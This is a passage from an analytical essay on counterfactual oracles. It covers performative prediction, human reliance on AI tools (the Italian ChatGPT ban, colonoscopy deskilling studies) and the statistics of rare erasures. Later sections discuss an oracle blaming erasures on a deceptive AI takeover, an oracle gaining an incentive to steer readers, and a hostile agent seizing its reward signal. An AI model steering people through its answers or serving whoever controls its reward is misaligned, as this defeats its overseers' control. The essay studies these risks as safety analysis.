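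Learning only from erased episodes thus removes part of the feedback. An oracle's answer about the next round still reflects some of it, because the question starts from a state that earlier readers have changed. The long-run answer under joint erasure is free of it, and the actual world then stays closest to the world without forecasts. But at ε = 0.6 that answer is 2.5 while the actual state settles at 6.25, so the answer is a poor guide to the actual world even after the drift stops.

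### Slow responses and lasting ones

Some kinds of memory only delay the gap. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a fixed share of the population's behaviour updates each round and the rest stays as it was. If 10% updates and people keep reading the same forecast, a is 0.9 and k is a tenth of the full response. The gap therefore levels off at the full response, which it would have reached after one round if everyone had reacted at once.

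In another example, several groups react to the same models with different delays. Retraining still settles if ε < γ/β, the same condition as in the theory without memory, but it takes longer. When people keep reading the same forecast, the gap reaches its full size as soon as the slowest group has reacted to it.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives examples of how much these delays vary. Traffic probably adapts within hours when navigation systems start to recommend different routes, whereas loan applicants may need years to work out how best to respond to a bank's new model. For the first few years, a slow response looks the same as a self-reinforcing one.

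Brown and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants in three groups. One group reacts to the bank's current model, another to the previous model and the third to the one before that. They used real financial records of 18,357 people for each group, but they assumed how applicants would respond. Unless applicants responded very strongly, the bank's models became highly accurate well before they stopped changing, so a forecaster's steady accuracy is weak evidence that people have finished adapting.

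### Accurate forecasts do not keep the worlds together

An oracle whose published forecasts come true would avoid the forecasting error, but it could move the actual world even further from the world without forecasts than a counterfactual oracle does. For the company whose actual profit becomes next year's starting point, the forecast that comes true from a starting point of 6 is 10.5, or 1.75 times as much. Over ten years, accurate forecasts multiply the profit by 1.75^10, or about 269, compared with 13.8 for the counterfactual oracle's forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

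The most general result on memory has a similar limit. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the data depend on the entire history of published models and assume nothing about how people respond. They study "no-regret" algorithms, whose average error over time is eventually no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Any such algorithm produces what they call a stable sequence of models, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on the data the sequence brought about. They see this as explaining why common training methods prevent runaway feedback.

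But they add that the data may never settle. The theorem limits the forecaster's errors relative to those of rival models on the same data, so it does not limit how far the data have moved from what they would have been without forecasts. It also applies to algorithms that learn from the actual world, which a counterfactual oracle does not do.

### What the models leave out

Much of what changes in ten years has nothing to do with forecasts. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that the earlier models with memory leave this out. In their model, a share α of the data comes from an outside process that the forecasts cannot affect, and the rest responds to the current forecast. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most (1 − α)·ε·β/γ, so a larger outside share makes retraining more likely to settle. The stable model itself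 moves as the outside process changes, and retraining stays close to it only if that change is slow.

An outside process is less of a complication for the gap between the two worlds. A recession that would happen with or without the forecasts happens in both worlds, so it adds noise but does not change the gap. The outside share also reduces k. If forecasts can influence only half of the company's profit, one reading adds about 0.15 instead of 0.3. However, Lee and Zrnic's model leaves out memory of earlier forecasts, so it cannot show how the remaining effect builds up.

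A loss of trust could slow the gap's growth. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the forecaster and so weaken its influence. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats a special case of the model with memory, in which a population's response depends on how accurate the predictor is for each group within it. Suppose that a = 1, but that people give the oracle less weight as the gap widens, so that k falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.15·d. The rule becomes d(t+1) = 0.85·d(t) + 0.3, and the gap levels off at 2 instead of growing forever.

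This brake works only if people notice the gap in time. The company's yearly forecasts are never off by more than the usual 30%, so its managers don't notice the gap until the tenth year, when they can check the long-range forecast.

The response to a forecast can also jump at a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo describe schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and cite evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates jump at that point. Near a cutoff, a tiny change in the forecast can change the outcome a lot, so no single k describes what a reading adds. Retraining can then alternate between two forecasts indefinitely. A counterfactual oracle would keep giving the same answer as long as the unread outcome stayed the same, but the gap between that answer and the actual outcome could be nearly zero or large, depending on which side of the cutoff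 the answer fell.

Nobody knows a or k for any real oracle, and they would be hard to measure even for ordinary predictive models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has mapped how real data respond across a range of deployed models. Such a map would be expensive and sometimes unethical to collect, and it would cover only the models that someone had tried. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone to measure how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly to its history and to the published models. Similarly, drift need not compound, but only evidence about a particular use could show that it doesn't.

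The recursion also assumes that the company keeps earning 6 when the forecasts stop, but managers who have relied on forecasts for years may do worse without them than managers who never had any. If losing the forecasts cut the profit by 10% a year, the company would earn 2.1 in the tenth year of a joint erasure. The oracle would correctly predict 2.1, while the actual profit would be 82.7, almost 40 times as much.

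## What people do when an answer they depend on is missing

In the first January, an erasure would hardly trouble the company's managers. They still employ analysts, their budget procedure is older than the oracle, and they are used to making a guess and correcting it later. If the forecast goes unread, they plan as they did the year before. By the eleventh January, the same erasure would disrupt the company's planning, because the analysts have left, nobody has run the customer survey for six years, and the board approves an investment only if a forecast comes with it.

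The managers have reached a state of reliance, in which people's skills, staffing and plans presuppose that answers will be available. Reliance changes what the oracle predicts, because the erasure world now includes the trouble people have without the forecast. It also splits the gap in two:

actual − erasure = (actual − never relied) + (never relied − erasure)

"Never relied" stands for the same company under managers who had kept up their old ways of planning. The first bracket is the gain from reading the forecasts, and the second is the loss that reliance causes once the forecasts stop. Suppose the company earns 7.8 with forecasts. Without them, it would earn 6 under managers who could still plan alone and 5 under managers who no longer can. The gap is then 2.8, of which 1.8 comes from reading the forecasts and 1 from reliance.

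People who rely on an answer can do worse when it is missing because they have lost skill, lack capacity or react badly to the loss. Managers who haven't made a forecast for ten years may have become bad at it, and younger ones may never have learned. The company may also no longer keep the staff, data and procedures that even a skilled manager would struggle to forecast without. Even people who could do the work themselves may react to the missing answer by putting off decisions, becoming cautious or looking for a substitute.

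Nobody has observed how people respond when a counterfactual oracle's answer is missing. The closest evidence comes from people who lost a chatbot or an image-recognition system, neither of which makes forecasts. What such a study measures also depends on its baseline. If researchers compare work after the tool is withdrawn with work from before anyone had it, the difference shows the harm from having relied on it. If they compare it with work done using the tool, the difference also includes the loss of the tool's help, so a fall in output may mean only that people have gone back to their old pace.

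### Waiting for the tool to come back

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) describes a study in which ten people in South Korea who depended heavily on chatbots were asked to go four consecutive working days without them. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. They wrote at least five diary entries a day, when they felt the urge to use a chatbot, and were interviewed for about an hour afterwards.

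Several participants waited. One told the researchers that she had been putting things off and ought to start on them now that the study was over. Another gave up on organising information, which she usually asked a chatbot to do. Others did the work to a lower standard. A student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor decided that her English didn't have to be perfect that week.

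The participants also looked for substitutes. They went back to search engines but found it tiresome to think up keywords. They were reluctant to ask other people because they expected to be a burden, but two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take, and the English teacher became nervous when she noticed how much longer she needed to find materials.

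Most of this looks like a reaction to the loss. People can send unpolished emails without having lost any skill, and putting off a task makes sense for someone who will have the chatbot back in four days. Managers are in a similar position after a single erasure. They know another forecast is due next January, so they may wait until then to decide on a second factory. After a joint erasure with a horizon of five years, waiting would harm them far more, and they would probably stop waiting sooner.

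The participants believed that they had lost skills too. All ten reported that chatbots had held back their learning, and the developer described himself as one "who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues more cautiously interpret the difficulties as signs that people have rearranged their work around instant help, not as evidence that anyone's abilities have declined. The diaries can't show whether skills declined, because the researchers did not measure anyone's work before or during the four days.

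The study probably also missed the tasks for which people relied on ChatGPT most. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. But an erasure need not make every decision worse. During the few days without help, participants felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own, and some worked out which tasks mattered to their profession.

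### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of everything they do in public projects, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere in Europe over the same dates.

In the first analysis of the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. That figure counts only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. On an average day, about 2.4% of users published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader counts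 of these users' activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the first four working days of the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier. They found no overall fall in the quantity or quality of output, although Italian users closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing less experienced programmers down with faulty code, or simply distracting them.

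Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion over a longer period. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They measured output by adding up the projects each user started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. During the ban, output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. Among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2%. More experienced users showed no clear change in output, but those with a middling amount of experience took up 15.2% fewer new programming languages.

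The two papers report opposite results for beginners, a rise in one and a fall in the other. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effects of losing ChatGPT, because programmers design, write and test code in cycles. This can't be the whole explanation, since their own largest weekly fall came in the first week of the ban, and they report that estimates from that week alone match those for the full month. The papers also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group covers about half of all users, so it mixes novices with people who had been programming on GitHub for several years. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used different comparison countries and mainly counted whether a user was active on a given day, not how much the user did. None of these differences clearly accounts for the opposite results.

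Both papers compare the ban with weeks in which Italians had ChatGPT, so their results measure the whole gap between having it and losing it. The 6.4% fall may reflect only the loss of ChatGPT's help, rather than programmers having become worse than they were before ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, which is hardly enough time for anyone to forget how to program or for a company to reorganise its staff around it. The ban is therefore better evidence about how people react than about what years of reliance would do.

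It is also unclear whether Italians lost access to all chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code. If many had, the ban should have harmed output less in the programming languages Copilot supported, but the effects were similar in supported and unsupported languages.

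People could also get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs and the use of Tor, a network with a similar purpose, jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues try to exclude this influence by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had set up a VPN by then. The jump makes that assumption doubtful. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than either paper's estimate.

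Managers would have fewer ways around a joint erasure, so the loss should be larger than it was in Italy if people obey the rules. But Italians quickly evaded a national ban, which suggests that many managers would at least try to find another source, such as a different AI forecasting system.

### Doctors who sometimes work without AI

The best evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that could become cancer. An AI system can draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. Because hospitals record what doctors find, researchers can isolate the effect of reliance by comparing unassisted examinations from before and after the doctors got used to this help.

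Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced the AI system into routine work in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to the Ynetnews article *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, examinations after the introduction were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the doctors couldn't reserve it for difficult cases.

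*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, as the review notes, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the difference.

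The finding may also reflect reduced effort more than lost skill. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that doctors might put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI. If a doctor looks less carefully because a box usually appears around anything suspicious, the doctor still has the skill and could start looking carefully again as soon as they know no box will appear.

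Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when the AI system is removed entirely. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

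| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors' average was higher in this last phase than before AI, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three inexperienced doctors who had found the fewest polyps before AI did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

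Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss might therefore fade once the AI system is gone. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it, but they caution that doctors' skills may have changed for other reasons over such a long time.

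The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations after AI was removed, in one case only 14. Individual results also varied a good deal, and three doctors in each group found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning.

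If Pedersen and colleagues are right about the difference, it matters which kind of erasure an oracle uses. A single erasure resembles the situation in Poland, because people make one decision without help among many made with it. One missing answer gives them no reason to change, so they keep all the habits that come with using the tool. A joint erasure is closer to the situation in Norway, because the help stops for long enough that people have to get used to working without it. Each missing answer could then do more harm under single erasure, even though people miss only one.

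### Skills nobody learned and records nobody kept

The experienced doctors in both studies had learned their work before the AI system arrived. A company that has used an oracle for thirty years would have few people left who learned to forecast without one. Its younger managers would have to learn during the erasure, which is likely to take longer than recovering an old skill.

Some evidence suggests that people learn less when a tool does part of the work. Bonabi and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which learners who practised with a large language model did significantly worse in a later exam without it than learners who had never had it. In Oh and colleagues' study, the student who had never written code without ChatGPT also said she didn't really want to learn how.

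Bonabi and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite, since Italian programmers took up fewer new programming languages while they lacked ChatGPT. But the researchers counted a language as new when a programmer first used it in a project. Someone who asked ChatGPT to write a program in an unfamiliar language would count as having taken up that language, even if they would be stuck without ChatGPT, so the measure is a better guide to what people attempt with the tool than to what they can do alone.

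None of the withdrawal studies measures missing capacity. They follow individuals for days, weeks or months, in workplaces that had not yet lost much of that capacity. The Polish and Norwegian hospitals still had experienced specialists and carried out examinations without AI. The programmers in Italy had the same manuals, colleagues and search engines as before. We can only reason about what would happen to an institution that had relied on a tool for years.

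The company could probably hire analysts within a few months, but they would find no customer survey for the past six years. They can start a new one, but it will take some time to show a trend, and nobody can now ask customers what they wanted three years ago. The board also still requires a forecast for every investment. It can change that rule in one meeting, but agreeing on a replacement may take much longer.

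Hiring would also be harder if other companies had relied on the same oracle. Oh and colleagues' participants could turn to people who still had chatbots, and a hospital whose AI system fails can ask another hospital for advice. But after a joint erasure, every company that used the oracle would need analysts at the same time, and the profession might have shrunk to almost nothing because nobody had been paying for its work. The total loss could then be much greater than the sum of the losses each company would suffer if it alone lost the forecasts.

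Researchers have worried about this kind of dependence since the early work on oracles. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists it among the dangers that remain even if an oracle can only answer questions, and warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or to society that people would not dare to turn it off. For its users, a joint erasure amounts to turning the oracle off at random. The more damage this did, the more tempting it would be for someone to open the automatic scorer's records and read the hidden answer. An oracle that predicted this would be earning its reward for an answer that people had read, so it would again have an incentive to steer them.

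### How quickly people recover

How strange the erasure world is when a question is settled depends on how much of the initial loss has faded by then. Suppose that lost skill, missing capacity and the reaction to the loss each cut the company's profit by 10 percentage points at first. The effect of the reaction halves every month as people stop waiting and get on with their work. The effect of lost skill halves every year as they practise, while the missing capacity never comes back.

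| Time since the erasure | Reaction | Lost skill | Missing capacity | Total cut in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| One month | 5 | 9.4 | 10 | 24.4 |
| Six months | 0.2 | 7.1 | 10 | 17.2 |
| One year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Five years | 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |

(The starting values and the speeds are made up. All figures are percentage points, rounded to one decimal place.)

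A question with a one-month horizon is about a company in the middle of an upheaval. After five years, the company differs from one that never relied on forecasts almost only in its missing capacity. If the managers could rebuild that capacity within three years, the cut would be only 0.3 points, and the oracle's five-year answer would describe a fairly ordinary company without forecasts. A long horizon therefore helps by giving people time to recover, but it also gives the effects of unread forecasts more time to build up.

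The Italian data are the only ones here that show recovery week by week. Each figure is Italian output relative to the last week before the ban, adjusted for changes in France and Portugal.

| Week | During the ban | After access returned |
|---|---|---|
| First | −7.9% | −1.3% |
| Second | −2.9% | −2.0% |
| Third | −0.7% | +0.6% |
| Fourth | −7.4% | +5.8% |

(Converted from the weekly estimates of Bonabi and colleagues.)

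Output appeared to recover quickly over the first three weeks of the ban, then fell again in the fourth. Only the first week's estimate is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for the fourth week's is weak. Even before the ban, the weekly estimates ranged from 1.4% below the reference week to 6.6% above it. The data fit a recovery within three weeks about as well as they fit a steady 6% loss with some noise.

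The figures from after the ban are less relevant to an erasure, because programmers had ChatGPT back. The novices are an exception. In the four weeks after access returned, their output was still 8.5% below its level before the ban, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Bonabi and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting disruption. If they are right, some of the damage from an outage can outlast it, perhaps because beginners abandoned projects and never resumed them.

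There is better evidence from Norway that people can recover without the tool. The examinations after the AI system was removed took place on average about four months later than those with AI for the experienced doctors, and about six months later for the others. By then, the doctors seem to have regained most of whatever they had lost. But the figures average over the whole phase, so they could hide a dip in the first few weeks, when a reaction to the loss would be strongest.

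Recovery also depends on whether people think it is worth the effort. Oh and colleagues' participants had no reason to relearn anything for just four days, though one of them expected that a year without chatbots would lead people to talk to each other more. Managers who know that a joint erasure will last five years have good reason to hire analysts in the first month, but those who have lost a single forecast will probably manage without it until the next one. Recovery might be slowest in an outage of uncertain length, because the answers always seem about to return.

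The assumption about recovery can change the oracle's answer a lot. In the earlier example, a company that lost 10% of its profit every year without forecasts earned 2.1 in the tenth year of a joint erasure. If the company lost 10% once and then held steady, it would earn 5.4, and if its managers recovered completely, it would be back at 6. The withdrawal studies support a loss that levels off or fades more than one that grows every year, but they come from workplaces that still had their old capacity.

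In that example, the company earned 82.7 with forecasts, so even the difference between 2.1 and 6 is a small part of the gap. Reliance matters more when reading the answers no longer brings much benefit. A company whose competitors all read the same forecasts may gain almost nothing from them and still be unable to plan without them, in which case nearly the whole gap would come from reliance.

Even if people adapt quickly to an erasure, its effect on the outcome may last. Suppose the managers panic in the first month and close the factory. A year later, they have analysts, a new survey and a sensible way to approve investments, and they can see that closing the factory was a mistake. In the recursion for the gap, the carry-over of that decision is close to 1, so the company's profit in the fifth year will still reflect the closure.

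## What the rarity of erasures does to the prediction

The examples so far assume that the oracle can work out how the company would fare without its forecasts, which is harder when erasures are rare. An oracle that reasons about why such a rare event happened may settle on a strange explanation and so predict a strange world. An oracle that learns only from erasures has very few examples.

How much each problem matters depends on the kind of system. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposed oracle learns from erasures that really happen. Hubinger and colleagues instead consider a prompted language model, which learns from existing text. Its user describes an erasure and asks what would follow.

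### Separate draws and a shared draw

The managers who ask about the tenth year in the first January, and then about the year ahead in each of the next nine Januaries, get ten answers. A joint erasure, which keeps later answers from influencing the outcome, has to hide all ten. At an erasure rate of 1%, the chance of this is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, if each answer has its own draw, and 1% if a single draw in the first January decides for all ten.

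Armstrong and O'Rourke already use one draw for several questions asked together. A shared draw extends this to questions not yet asked. If the draw results in an erasure, nobody may read any oracle answer until the tenth year is over.

### When tampering is likelier than luck

People who have built a powerful predictor will hardly ever ignore it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about how a language model would explain a world in which people do ignore it. The model may infer that the most likely cause is a deceptive AI that has already taken control, and then predict what that AI would write.

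Their remedy is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the model if a random number generator produces a certain number, which gives them an ordinary reason to leave the model's output unread. The model should know that people made this commitment, or were at least willing to, so that a world in which they make it looks normal. The generator also has to be truly random, such as one based on quantum physics. A hostile AI can't influence a truly random number, so the result is equally likely whether or not such an AI exists, and is no evidence that one does.

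Hubinger and colleagues remain pessimistic, partly because a report that the number came up doesn't prove that the generator was random. A hostile AI might have hacked it or tricked people into trusting a fake one.

Some made-up numbers show when this matters. Suppose the model gives a probability q of one in a million to a hostile AI that controls the draws and would turn every one of them into an erasure. Let p be the probability that the erasures happen by luck. Once the model takes the erasures as given, the probability of tampering is very nearly

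q / (q + p)

| Separate draws that must all result in an erasure | Probability by luck | Probability of tampering, given the erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a shared draw) | 10^-2 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 1% |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 50% |
| 4 | 10^-8 | 99% |
| 10 | 10^-20 | Almost 100% |

Luck remains by far the better explanation if the draw is shared. But with ten separate draws, tampering is 10^14 times as likely as luck, so a model that reasoned correctly would describe a world controlled by a hostile AI.

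These results depend heavily on the model's own estimate of q, which its user may not know. At q = 1%, tampering is about as likely as chance to explain the erasures, even with a shared draw. Hubinger and colleagues think the estimate could be quite high by the time models are this capable, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built. They suggest finding out what probabilities the model gives to various events before asking it about any of them. However, a hostile AI that would fake the erasures only one time in a thousand counts a thousandth as much as one that always would.

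A random number generator also can't make people keep their promise, and ten years is a long time to leave useful forecasts unread. If the model predicts that only one group in a thousand would manage it, the probability of a completed ten-year erasure falls from 1% to 10^-5, and the probability of tampering rises from 0.01% to 9%.

A trained oracle has a version of the same problem. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists this as one of several dangers that the design leaves open: the oracle predicts that a hostile agent will take over its reward signal, and gives answers that benefit that agent. Rare erasures make this worse. If the ordinary scorer rewards the oracle after only 1% of its answers, but the hostile agent would reward it after every one, the oracle weights a takeover a hundred times as heavily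 as its probability alone would suggest.

Experience gives a trained oracle some protection that a prompted model lacks. If ordinary outcomes have followed hundreds of erasures, an oracle that kept predicting takeovers would have lost reward each time. But past outcomes can't rule out a future takeover, and even a small probability of one can shift an average. Suppose the company would earn 6 after an ordinary erasure, but a hostile AI would report a profit of ten million to the scorer. If the chance of tampering is 0.01%, the expected value is about 1,006. Capping recorded profits at 100 would lower it to about 6.01, and an oracle that reported the median would answer 6 with or without the cap.

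### Suspecting a simulation

People in the predicted world may also conclude that they are in a simulation, which could change their behaviour substantially. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if an event is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation, people who live through it have strong evidence that they are in one.

The strength of the evidence again depends on how unlikely the erasures were. If the company's managers live through an erasure that had a 1% chance, their odds of being in a simulation built to contain one go up by a factor of 100. Someone who started at one in a million would still put the probability at only one in ten thousand. Ten such independent erasures in a row would multiply the odds by 10^20, which is enough to overcome almost any initial doubt.

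A trained oracle would not be mistaken to predict such behaviour, because managers who experience a real erasure have the same evidence and the scorer records the results of whatever they do. A shared draw keeps the evidence weak for them as well.

The predictor may also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a lucky draw could raise that probability, and the model might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly alter the world. Wei Dai raises a similar concern about trained oracles, which might predict that the operators of a simulation will change the training signal at a particular moment. Describing the erasure better doesn't help, because anything a user describes could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model with a fixed, physical representation of how its data reach it, but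 they think confirming that a model has one would probably require tools for inspecting its internal workings.

A more mundane error affects only prompted models. If the description is unlikely enough, the model may identify it as a prompt and predict how a user would continue it instead of what would happen in the world. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

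### One scored outcome in a thousand years

A trained oracle's protection depends on learning from erasures. Wei Dai describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. The learning continues while people use the oracle, and an erasure means that the random draw has picked the current question as a training example.

Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the advantage of choosing examples this way for systems that people supervise. The draw comes after the system has answered. As long as the system can't predict the draw, the questions it learns from can't differ noticeably from the ones whose answers people use. A system that answers the scored questions well must therefore answer the others well too. For an oracle, answering well means predicting the erasure world accurately, so the guarantee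 doesn't limit the gap between the erasure world and the actual world.

The prediction also requires some scored questions. Suppose people use a shared draw with an erasure rate of 1%, and ask each new question only after events have settled the last one.

| Horizon | Questions in a century | Expected scored outcomes in a century |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 36,500 | 365 |
| One month | 1,200 | 12 |
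| One year | 100 | 1 |
| Ten years | 10 | 0.1 |

At an erasure rate of 1%, ten-year questions produce one scored outcome every 1,000 years. With ten separate draws, they would produce one every 10^21 years. In their experiment with 26 companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the oracle's progress against the number of erased episodes, with a marker every 500. At the 1% rate, 500 erased episodes take 50,000 questions, or half a million years for ten-year questions.

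People could ask a ten-year question every January instead of waiting for the last one to be settled. There would then be a 1% chance of a joint erasure each January, and a scored outcome would arrive about every 109 years, after an average of 99 years with answers and ten without. But people would spend about 9% of the time without answers, compared with 1% if they asked once a decade. Either way, each scored ten-year outcome requires ten years without forecasts.

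Asking more questions under the same draw adds less than it seems to. One erasure could cover all 26 companies and yield 26 outcomes, but a recession in that decade would affect most of them. If the correlation between any two companies' profits is 0.3, then for estimating how companies do on average, m companies are worth only

m / (1 + 0.3 × (m − 1))

independent outcomes. That comes to 3.1 for 26 companies and 3.3 for a thousand. The oracle could still learn a good deal about which kinds of company do better than others, but it would have seen only one decade without forecasts.

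A participant in the forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that rare feedback might also mislead the oracle. If the score is minus the squared error, a perfect answer scores zero, which is also what the oracle gets whenever people read its answer. An oracle that could not tell the two cases apart would have 99% of its answers, good or bad, rewarded as perfect. Over enough questions, the best answer still has the highest average score. An error of 3 lowers the average by 0.09, and an error of 1 lowers it by 0.01. But with only a few erasures, an oracle could easily favor a bad answer that happened never to be scored. Others in the thread proposed skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, and training the oracle on other data before it starts to learn from erasures. The first participant agreed that both would help.

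Christiano is fairly optimistic about how much data is needed. He expects a sophisticated system that learns mostly from unlabelled examples to need about as much data as one with no labels at all. On this view, an oracle could learn how companies work from everything else it observes and need erasures mainly to learn which world to predict. But his labels come from people, who can produce more by working longer, and there is no similar way to get ten-year outcomes sooner.

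### Learning about ten years from one

An oracle trained on many short-run outcomes and almost no long-run ones has to extrapolate to the long run. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty for language models. A model trained on data in chronological order gets either very few examples of predicting the future or only examples that reach a short way ahead. They think developers could probably extend a model that reliably predicts one minute ahead by applying it repeatedly, but they are less confident that it would predict well over long horizons without further work.

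An oracle trained only on one-year erasures can go wrong when it repeats the one-year step. The company that loses 10% of its profit only once, in the first year without forecasts, earns 5.4 instead of 6 in the tenth year of a joint erasure. The oracle's training data include many such losses but no second year without forecasts, because people always had their answers back by then. If the oracle treats every year as the first and applies the loss ten times, it predicts 2.1.

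Records from before anyone used an oracle cover whole decades without forecasts, but the companies in them had never relied on an oracle, so these records would suggest an answer of 6. Neither source includes a company that relied on forecasts and then spent ten years without them, which is the example the oracle needs.

Old records also leave open which world the oracle should predict. Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that an oracle could learn to predict either the real world or the world as it would be without a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues explain that the model's predictions never influenced the historical data, so those data neither reward nor penalise the model for taking its influence into account. Scored erasures do determine which world it should predict, but only at horizons where there are enough of them. An oracle might predict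 the erasure world on one-month questions but give something closer to a self-fulfilling forecast on ten-year ones, and many decades could pass before a score revealed the difference.

### The price of a shared draw

Separate draws also let rival oracles push each other towards a self-fulfilling forecast, even on short questions. This can happen even if the oracles don't predict each other's answers, because each one learns from outcomes that the other's forecasts have influenced.

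Suppose two oracles both start by predicting 6 for a company that would earn 6 without a forecast. When one oracle's forecast is erased, the other's is usually still visible, so the company earns 7.8 and the first oracle learns to predict that. Their predictions then rise towards 10.5 in the same steps as under ordinary retraining. At an erasure rate of 1%, both forecasts are erased together in one in a hundred of an oracle's erasures, which lowers the final prediction only to 10.39. If a single random draw decided whether to erase both forecasts, both oracles would keep predicting 6.

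A shared draw therefore makes joint erasure likely enough to learn from, keeps rival oracles from training each other, and makes luck a believable explanation for the missing answers. But it does this by cutting everyone off at the same time, including every analyst and competitor who might have helped.

If the hardship leads people to open the hidden answers early, the scorer has to discard the outcome, and the remaining outcomes are no longer a fair sample. Suppose that half of all ten-year erasures would leave the company earning 2 and half would leave it earning 6, for an average of 4. If people open the answers early in three out of four bad decades and in none of the good ones, four good decades remain for every bad one, and the average rises to 5.2. An oracle trained on these outcomes would overestimate how well the company does without forecasts, and more data of the same kind would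 not correct the error.

### Trained oracles and prompted models

| Problem | Trained oracle | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the erasure on a hostile AI | Possible, but ordinary outcomes after past erasures count against it | Yes, with no scored erasures to correct it |
| Takes the description of an erasure for a prompt | No, because erasures really happen | Yes |
| Believes its data come from a simulation | Yes | Yes |
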